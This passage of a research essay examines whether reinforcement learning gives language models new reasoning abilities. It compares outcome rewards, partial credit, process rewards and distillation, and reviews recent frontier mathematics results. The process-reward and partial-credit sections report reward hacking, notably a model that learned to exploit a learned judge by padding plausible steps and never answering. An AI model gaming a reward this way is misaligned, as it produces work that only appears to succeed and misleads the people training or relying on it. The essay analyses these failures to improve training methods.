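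Partial credit failed on a harder family, where the share of passed test cases rose modestly but no program ever passed all of them. The successful run also learned from more than one bit per episode, because the share of passed tests is a finer signal than right or wrong. The run does show that a fairly short period of richer feedback can enable a model to learn the rest from outcome rewards alone.

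### How much pretraining has to supply

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the difficulty of the practice tasks and the model's earlier training. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained copies with GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. In their tests, an answer counted as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

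On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's score when it had one attempt but never when it had 128. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, the result depended on which problems the model practiced on. Practicing on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, consistently raised the score with 128 attempts, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points. Practicing on problems that were already easy, or so hard that almost every attempt failed, worked less well.

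Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence". They use it to reconcile the two sides of the debate, because standard mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble much of what a model has already seen, while the studies that report new skills mostly use unfamiliar tasks. They also suggest periodically retesting the model on the pool of tasks and moving practice to those that have newly come within its reach. This would be the five-step procedure without a hand-made sequence, but the experiments described here used fixed difficulty ranges.

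A second experiment varied how often, if at all, the basic parts appeared in pretraining. The word problems came in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and one setting appeared in pretraining only in the simplest two-operation problems. When these examples made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, later reinforcement learning failed to produce the skill in that setting, even though half of its practice problems used it. At 1%, the model succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations, although it had seen no long solutions in that setting during pretraining.

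If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% of this pretraining text is 100 million tokens. In a run of 14.8 trillion tokens, the size DeepSeek used for V3, 1% would be 148 billion. The experiment used only one amount of pretraining, so it can't show whether the share or the absolute number of tokens matters. If the absolute number matters, a frontier model's pretraining text will include enough tokens on even quite obscure subjects.

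Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how early reinforcement learning can begin. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and tried GRPO on versions saved along the way. GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of the version saved after 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. On versions saved at 10 billion tokens or later, GRPO alone did about as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model was given no worked solutions after pretraining.

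Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. The published scores come from the runs that worked, so they make early training look more dependable than it was. The model had also seen about 800 million tokens of mathematics by the 4-billion mark, since a fifth of its text was mathematical. This may explain why *Probe with Participation Trophies* found no benefit from correct rewards early in the pretraining of OLMo-2.

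Gains were smaller on the harder MATH problems. A model four times as large scored higher but didn't gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially. Making more attempts per question didn't change the final result, so in this setting extra sampling didn't make up for knowledge missing from pretraining.

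Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised GSM8K scores at both 1 and 32 attempts. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, it raised the score at 1 attempt but lowered it at 32. They conclude that the fine-tuning causes the narrowing. It can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Some of those losses appeared only at a hundred or more attempts, so 32 attempts may be too few to reveal such losses.

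### Acquiring a part that is missing

The successes so far all involve recombining existing skills. Before reinforcement learning began, the model could already apply the string functions and grammar rules and solve the two-operation word problems. Training taught it to chain, merge or extend these skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* proposes recombination as the general explanation for why reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar tasks.

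Training usually failed when the model lacked a skill the task needed. Yuan and colleagues tested whether learning to combine string functions would help a model solve Countdown puzzles, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. In a model that already knew the basics of Countdown, accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. A model without those basics failed completely. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball model stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting positions from which the motion repeats exactly. *OMEGA* also reports accuracy near zero in most settings where the model needed a new strategy.

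In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a method it lacks, using arithmetic on eleven relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They taught one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to work only forwards, a second to work only backwards and a third to use either method at random. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The third model learned which method suited which problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and neither developed the method it lacked.

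This is good evidence that a model doesn't readily develop a second strategy when its first one works some of the time. Training keeps rewarding the first strategy when it succeeds, and the second never appears among the attempts. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 updates, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, shortcuts had hardly begun to appear after that many updates.

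There is no sharp line between learning a new skill and combining existing ones, because every method consists of smaller operations. Working backwards, for example, is a sequence of subtractions and divisions, which any Qwen model can perform. Whether it counts as a new skill or a new combination depends on how small the steps are, and in practice on how likely the model is to put them together by chance. If that takes five unlikely choices in a row and no easier task rewards the first two or three, the model won't find the method even though it can perform every step.

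Arbitrary facts, by contrast, cannot be worked out by reasoning. A model that has never been told what func_16 does would have to guess and learn from the rewards, and a wrong guess at a ten-letter output rules out only one possibility among trillions. One sentence of text would supply the definition. For knowledge of this kind, the limit on bits per episode applies in full, and pretraining is far more efficient. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach basic skills and their combinations together, but they consider random exploration an inefficient way to find complex basic skills.

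### From small experiments to frontier training

These experiments can identify causes because their tasks are so simple. The researchers knew every part of each task, could check every answer and often trained on a single family of problems. Most of the models had between 100 million and 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in mathematics, programming or science have less clear boundaries and combine in more varied ways.

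*Composition-RL* (2026) is closer to ordinary practice. It joins existing problems into chains, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were trained on chains of two and tested on chains of three. Averaged over eight attempts, the smallest scored 69%, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. The models trained on the original problems already solved a large share of these chains, so the gains show better reliability on longer tasks but don't show that the models gained a new ability.

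Frontier models are pretrained on far more subjects than the small models, so they lack fewer component skills and can combine the ones they have in many more ways. This breadth also makes it hard to tell whether a skill is new, because nobody can search trillions of tokens for every earlier example of a method.

The number of attempts is a more serious obstacle. Sun and colleagues' model needed about 345,600 attempts to get through the flat period for one family of puzzles. At that rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would be enough for 15 such skills. The illustrative run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for about 36,000 with episodes of 10,000 tokens, but only about 360 with episodes of a million tokens. Skills that share parts would need fewer attempts, and harder ones would need more. Sun and colleagues also point out that a model training on a large mixed collection of problems attempts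 each hard one so rarely that it may never succeed often enough to start improving.

Finding the right tasks also takes compute. To learn which tasks a model fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in 128, a developer has to run 128 attempts at each. Checking the 85,000 prompts that DeepSeek generated for V3.2's agents just once would take 10.9 million attempts, twice as many as R1-Zero made in all of its training. If each attempt were a million tokens long, the check would use about 2% of the illustrative budget, since the developer has to generate the text but not train on it. A developer could repeat the check several times during a run within that budget, and could avoid most of the extra compute by reusing results from training.

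Suitable intermediate tasks may be harder to find than compute. A programming project can be split into functions with their own tests, and a long proof into lemmas that a program can check. But an unanswered scientific question may have no agreed list of easier questions that require the same steps.

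## Ways to get more than one bit from an episode

An episode usually produces more information than a right-or-wrong reward records. A program that fails may print an error message naming the faulty line, and a failed proof has a first wrong step. A method can get past the one-bit limit only by using information from a source other than that reward, such as a more detailed checker, a person, another model or the environment. Methods that only spread the same reward more sensibly over the steps of an attempt can speed up learning, but they don't raise the limit.

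### Partial credit

The option that needs the least extra compute is to have the checker report more than pass or fail. If a program faces ten unit tests, the number it passes can take eleven values, so the reward can carry up to log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits without the model writing any more text. Partial credit helps most when every attempt fails, and a short period of it was enough to get training started on Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria puzzles.

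The main danger is that a model can collect partial credit without getting closer to a solution. If 70% of the test tapes in such a puzzle should be rejected, a program that rejects everything scores 0.7, and GRPO favours it over a nearly correct program that scores 0.6. Partial credit was also not enough for Sun and colleagues' harder puzzles.

### Estimating success partway through

A developer can also estimate an attempt's chance of success at each point and credit each step with the change in that estimate. Suppose the chance starts at 0.3 and goes to 0.6, then 0.5, then 1. The three steps earn +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, so the middle step receives negative credit even though the attempt succeeded.

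Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that these changes in the chance of success, called advantages, are valid step rewards, because a model that maximises them also maximises the original reward. When a model writes text without outside input, the changes add up to the final outcome minus the starting chance, here 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so extra steps can't raise the total. They also prove that rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse model. Under that reward, a model with a 90% chance of success would receive another 0.9 for every line of padding.

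The estimates can come from a network that learns from finished attempts. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses final outcomes to train a network to score partial solutions, then marks the first step where the score drops sharply as the first error. The network still learns about correctness only from outcome rewards. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues object in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) that such networks use a lot of memory and keep the information bottleneck of a single number.

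Another way to get the estimates is to restart the model many times from the same point and count the successes. This adds information because each continuation earns its own reward, but it takes a lot of compute. If the true chance of success is 50%, a hundred continuations give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Doing this at 20 points in one solution takes 2,000 continuations, which use about as much compute as 1,000 full attempts if a continuation is on average half as long as a full attempt.

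### Process rewards

A process reward scores each step, and the extra information comes from whoever judges the steps. The best-known early result comes from choosing between finished solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's mathematical solutions and trained a verifier on their judgements. This verifier performed about 8% better than one trained only on final answers.

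A model trained against a judge with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit it. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, compared three kinds of reward using the same algorithm, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,600 attempts per run. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of 100 held-out mathematics problems. Outcome rewards raised this to 52%. With process rewards from a network that judged every line, accuracy peaked at 48% and then fell to zero in all 18 runs, because the model had learned to write plausible steps until it ran out of space and never give an answer.

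This failure came partly from the training rule, which credited each line with the scores of all the lines after it, so a solution with many lines produced updates about nine times as strong as normal. The judge also wasn't given the correct answer. Crediting each line only for how much it changed the chance of success would have removed the incentive to add lines, but the model could still have exploited the judge's errors in estimating those changes.

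DeepSeek had met similar problems on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a model can learn to exploit a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes more compute and complicates training. The developers also tried tree search, in which a model explores several continuations at each point and a network estimates which are promising. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they had to cap the number explored, which could trap the model in poor solutions. They also found it hard to train a network accurate enough to guide the search. They added that their failures didn't prove either method unworkable.

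Since then, developers have found ways to avoid some of these problems. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* restarts attempts partway through, which keeps one useful feature of tree search without needing a network to guide the search. Scoring every token removes the need to define a step, and an existing language model can do the scoring, so nobody has to label steps. Gernitis's runs suggest that cheating a learned judge is still a problem.

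### Scores from a stronger model

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and a stronger teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.1 in natural logarithms. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is about +0.7. Every token gets a score, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 scores. The student writes the text itself because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains, training on a teacher's text prepares a student for the situations the teacher gets into rather than the ones the student will reach.

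Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says that the developers of Qwen3 trained small models this way with about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and got better results. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920 for a model that reached 70% on AIME 2024. The ratios match, so both reports may describe one experiment. Other reported savings from the technique reach a hundredfold, probably because they count different resources.

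None of these savings accounts for the compute used to train the teacher. The scores carry information about what the teacher would write, which is useful only because someone has already trained the teacher, often with outcome rewards. Distillation can copy an ability into a smaller model with little compute or, as DeepSeek did for V4, combine several specialists in one model. It can't directly supply an ability that no available teacher has, and Hübotter and colleagues note that developers trying to surpass the best existing models often have no stronger teacher.

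Distillation also trains the student to resemble its teacher, which is a different goal from being right. In Gernitis's comparison, distillation from an 8-billion-parameter model reached 43%, compared with 52% for outcome rewards, even though it gave the student far more scores per attempt. The test was somewhat unfair to distillation, because the teacher's solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens and the student could write only 1,536. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of later research, reports that the usual token-by-token score is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

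Gernitis tested whether richer feedback needs a larger LoRA adapter to store it, as the bit count suggests. A rank-1 adapter matched full training with all three kinds of reward, which weakens the case for explaining adapter size by information alone. But each run produced at most 2.5 million tokens, so even the token-by-token scores may not have provided enough information to fill the smallest adapter, which has about a million parameters.

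### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation replaces the stronger teacher with the same model after it has seen some feedback. Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In one of their examples, a model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The model then rereads its answer with the feedback in view, and the probability of the tokens that extend the range to n falls. Each possible token at each position gets the advantage

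log(probability with feedback) − log(probability without feedback).

The model doesn't have to write a new answer, so the extra compute is small. The new information comes from the environment, as an error message or a failed test. If there is no written feedback, SDPO shows the model one of its own successful attempts at the same question. In that case, everything the model learns about the checker still comes from right-or-wrong rewards, and any gain comes from using those rewards better.

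Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. They also tested a version that averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per attempt, to separate the effect of richer feedback from that of finer credit. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both seemed to help. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO.

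In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the programming scores came from problems the model had trained on. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the evaluation used all of them. The researchers repeated the experiment with half the problems kept out of training. The table gives the percentage-point change in score after 200 updates, averaged over four runs.

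| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +22.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +18.3 |

SDPO learned to solve its training problems, including on test cases it hadn't seen, but that didn't help with other problems. With the two Qwen models, it also lost its lead on the training problems. GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates, while Hübotter and colleagues had stopped after about 80. If the new split used the same 131 problems, each model trained on only about 65, which makes memorising easy. SDPO might do better with a larger collection, but GRPO improved on new problems with the same small set.

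The science results followed a similar pattern. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time, either one of four sciences or the use of software tools. On new questions from the training subject, SDPO and GRPO had about the same average accuracy, 66.1% and 67.0%. Training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on code and measured forgetting on general benchmarks.

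A related method, in which the model sees a reference solution while scoring its own attempt, had reportedly improved results in mathematics. Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the solution mattered. They let the teacher (the model when scoring) use Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, but switched that mode off for the student (the model when answering). Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with the mode off rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution, to 33.2% when it saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it saw no solution. When the teacher's thinking mode was also off, accuracy barely changed. The student had therefore learned to reason at length again, without needing information from the solutions.

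To find out why more detailed feedback helped so little, the researchers compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise the reward on new programming problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones, and negative when a small step would lower the reward. For Qwen3-8B it was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's updates varied much less between runs, but they tended to lower the reward on new problems. For the other two models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero and again below GRPO's. These measurements apply only to the start of training, but they are consistent with the final scores.

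One possible reason is that finding a mistake can take as much reasoning as avoiding it. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research in which models had to write out their reasoning to locate errors. A self-teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing text cannot do that. It may detect a wrong range in a one-line function but miss a flawed idea at the start of a long proof.

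Self-distillation looks more promising when the aim is to solve one particular problem, because what the model learns doesn't have to carry over to others. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on individual programming problems that it had solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling and 36% for a conversation in which the model kept seeing its earlier feedback. SDPO solved one problem after 321 attempts, while neither alternative solved it in 2,750. Every failed attempt produced an error message, so SDPO had feedback to learn from before the first success, when outcome rewards couldn't have helped. The comparison covered only nine problems, and the researchers had excluded any that none of the methods could solve.

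### The written hints in Composer 2.5

Cursor uses a similar technique for mistakes that hardly affect the final reward. In its example, a coding agent tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and goes on to make hundreds of other calls. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools, and recomputes the model's probabilities. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities for that turn only, while the usual reward still applies to the whole episode.

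Outcome rewards would correct such a mistake very slowly. Suppose it occurs in half of all attempts and lowers the success rate from 50.5% to 49.5%. Each reward would carry about 0.00007 bits of evidence that the mistake matters, so it would take about 100,000 attempts to gather the 7 bits that 1,000 attempts supplied in the earlier example of a model checking its arithmetic. With a hint, the developer supplies the judgement that the mistake matters the first time it appears.

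The hints work only for mistakes that a person or program can recognise and describe. Cursor applied them to tool use, coding style and how the model communicates. Writing a hint is much harder when the agent has chosen the wrong design for a program, because whoever writes the hint has to know a better design.

Cursor hasn't reported how much the hints improved the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5 a score of 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8% of Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model at the time. But Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

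Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, measured the effect of written feedback separately. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write instructions for a larger one, whose parameters stayed fixed. When the small model could also read written critiques of earlier instructions, it learned up to 2.4 times as fast, but its final scores were only modestly higher. This use of feedback differs from Cursor's because the critiques were part of the model's input.

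### Whether outcome rewards need more data in principle

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are not much less informative than step rewards. They show how to estimate the reward of each step in a fixed collection of attempts when only the total reward of each attempt is known.

Suppose a route has 20 rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. Every door has a hidden score, and a walker learns only the total at the end. After a few hundred random walks, the walker can compare the average total for walks that used the left door in room 7 with the average for walks that used the right door. The other doors add about the same amount to both averages, so the walker can find the better door in every room this way without ever taking the best route, which a random walk follows about once in a million times.

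Their theorem makes this general. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in predicting a new policy's reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward rules being considered and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy takes any particular step in any particular situation than the policy that collected the data. In the example C is 2, because the best policy always chooses a door that the random walker chose half the time. Step rewards need the same kind of coverage, so outcome rewards multiply the number of attempts needed by at most a power of the number of steps. That increase can still be large, because the number of attempts in the guarantee grows a thousandfold when the number of steps grows tenfold.

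The coverage assumption fits language models badly. In the example, different routes pass through the same rooms, but a language model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two texts that differ never become the same again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that for models that choose one token at a time, covering every step amounts to covering whole attempts. If a base model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts and the trained model nearly always solves it, C is at least about 100,000. A language model can recognise that two differently worded passages make the same point, which may restore some of the benefit of shared rooms, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

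Poor coverage also weakens the guarantee for step rewards when the model learns from a fixed collection of attempts. Step rewards have a clearer advantage when the model collects new attempts as it learns. In the five-step task from the previous section, a model with a reward for each step can learn the steps one at a time, while a model with only the final reward must complete all five by chance before it receives any reward.

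*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to learners that collect their own attempts. Outcome rewards are again sufficient if coverage is good, but the paper also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown quantities in the reward rule. With step rewards, it grows roughly with d². This example rules out a general proof that outcome rewards always need only slightly more data, but because the problem is artificial, it doesn't show that mathematics or programming is like this.

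### What mixed training can show about outcome rewards

When a developer combines outcome rewards with richer feedback, the model's success doesn't show whether outcome rewards alone would have been enough. Composer 2.5 learned from hints as well as rewards, and V4's final model learned from the token probabilities of specialists. Without a matching run that leaves out the richer feedback, nobody can tell how much it contributed. Outcome rewards alone might have produced the same model with a larger training budget.

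The source of the information matters more here than the number of scores per attempt. A network that estimates success partway through an attempt may score every token, but if it learned only from outcomes, the language model's success still counts as evidence for outcome rewards. The same is true of SDPO when the only feedback is the model's own correct solutions. A teacher's probabilities, an error message or a developer's hint adds information that the outcome reward didn't contain.

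## What frontier results can show, and what a decisive test would need

The experiments that compared a reinforcement-learned model with its base model used small models or short training runs. Frontier models have had far more reinforcement learning, and some now prove previously unproved mathematical statements. If a large budget can give a model reasoning that its base model lacked, these proofs are a natural place to look for it.

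### Results on hard and open problems

In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. According to the technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. The corrections probably explain little of the rise. The 2025 model solved two or three problems, and even three out of 43 would be only 7%. Grading errors may have hidden a few more successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that five earlier entries got credit for one problem after a repair to the grader in January 2026.

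Astra is far more reliable on such problems than the best model of 2025. Elicitation alone could have produced that improvement if Astra's base model can solve most of the problems within a few thousand attempts, but outsiders can't run the base model to find out.

Open problems make a harder test, because the training text contains no complete solution to reproduce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude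 models resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more. The numbers in the first column come from Bloom's catalogue.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
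| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On a first inspection, the six disproofs of conjecture 74 use three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of conjecture 126, so Astra doesn't depend on finding one particular argument for either result. But it failed in all 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a large release from OpenAI that month.

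The older models' failures are weak evidence that they lacked the ability. The four models made eight attempts in total at conjectures 74 and 126, and eight failures are compatible with an average pass rate of up to 31%. They also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can be a large project in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to write in Lean. Properly testing whether the ability was absent would cost too much. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. At $300 each, that many attempts at a single conjecture would cost $4.9 million.

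Earlier models could also prove at least one of Astra's results. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, including a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which had been an open question in algebra. Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same thing in ordinary chat sessions. These models had an advantage because their users already knew the problem was solvable. Both had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what a base model can do.

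### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's largest set of results is also the least settled. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The first withdrawals came within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

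In late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them relevant and found a Lean proof for only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At the start of December, more than half of the main results still depended on arguments that no computer had checked, and experts had examined only some of those arguments.

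OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. The disclosure partly addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, that companies announce successes but not failures. But OpenAI published neither the failed problems nor its prompts, so outsiders can't judge how hard the 4,000 problems were or how much guidance the model received.

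### Whether a valid proof contains new reasoning

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but a person has to check that it is the statement the developer announced. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks the model may have found two solutions.

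A similar difficulty arose in October, when OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on, and that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to support the claim. The submission then passed stronger tests that the committee wrote. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes the result's significance, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it.

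Even a correct and important proof may contain no new method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques in new ways, and that a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Much of the evidence so far fits this pattern. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August use ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Quanta Magazine, however, describes an earlier AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem, and reports that related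 techniques soon solved other problems.

A proof that combines known techniques still counts as new reasoning, as defined here, if the base model wouldn't produce that combination in thousands of attempts. These results suggest that frontier models can combine known methods at a very high level, but they don't show whether the models acquired this ability in pretraining or in reinforcement learning.

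### What else changed

Two frontier models released a year apart differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning they received. The newer one may have a better base model. Industry analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its earlier problems with pretraining (*RL Environments and RL for Science*). They also report that developers reuse records from earlier reinforcement-learning runs in later stages of training, including mid-training.

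This recycling makes the origin of a skill hard to trace. Suppose a model learns a new method through outcome rewards, and its developer adds the successful attempts to the next model's mid-training. The next model can then use the method before its own reinforcement learning begins. Comparing that model before and after reinforcement learning would suggest that the training had only elicited the method, even though reinforcement learning on the earlier model had produced it. The comparison would give the same result if the mid-training examples had come from human experts.

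The reward may also carry more information than whether an answer was right. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers hire specialists to write full solutions and detailed grading rubrics, and to mark errors in models' answers. Any of these can teach a model a skill it would never have learned from outcome rewards alone.

Frontier models also get more time to think, so a base model that stops after a page of working has no comparable chance. OpenAI's researchers extended the thinking time from minutes to hours when they prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them, Hsu, told Scientific American that this "gave surprising gains". The Navier–Stokes solution took the model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

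Tools widen the gap further. In Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, each model could run code, use a computer algebra system, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. On a similar benchmark, OEIS Open, delegation and the library of papers made no difference compared with a simpler agent. These extras may therefore matter less than thinking time, although that comparison didn't test models without tools.

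### Same base, more reinforcement learning

Comparing models with the same base removes the largest of these differences. Cursor trained Composer 1 and 1.5 from the same base, but used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for 1.5. Cursor reports that on its own benchmark of real coding problems, the newer model quickly overtook the older one and kept improving, most of all on difficult tasks. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can keep improving a commercial model even after it has used more compute than pretraining did.

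Greater reliability can produce larger gains on difficult tasks even if a model has learned no new abilities. In the earlier example, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% added 70 percentage points on a 20-step problem. On a three-step problem, it would add only 24. Cursor also trained Composer 1.5 to think briefly about easy problems and to keep thinking about hard ones until it had a satisfactory answer, so the tasks with the largest gains were also those on which it reasoned longest. Like Composer 2, it learned to continue from its own summaries when it ran out of space. Cursor published no scores for many attempts per task and no tests on subjects outside coding, so the comparison can't show whether training elicited existing abilities or produced new reasoning.

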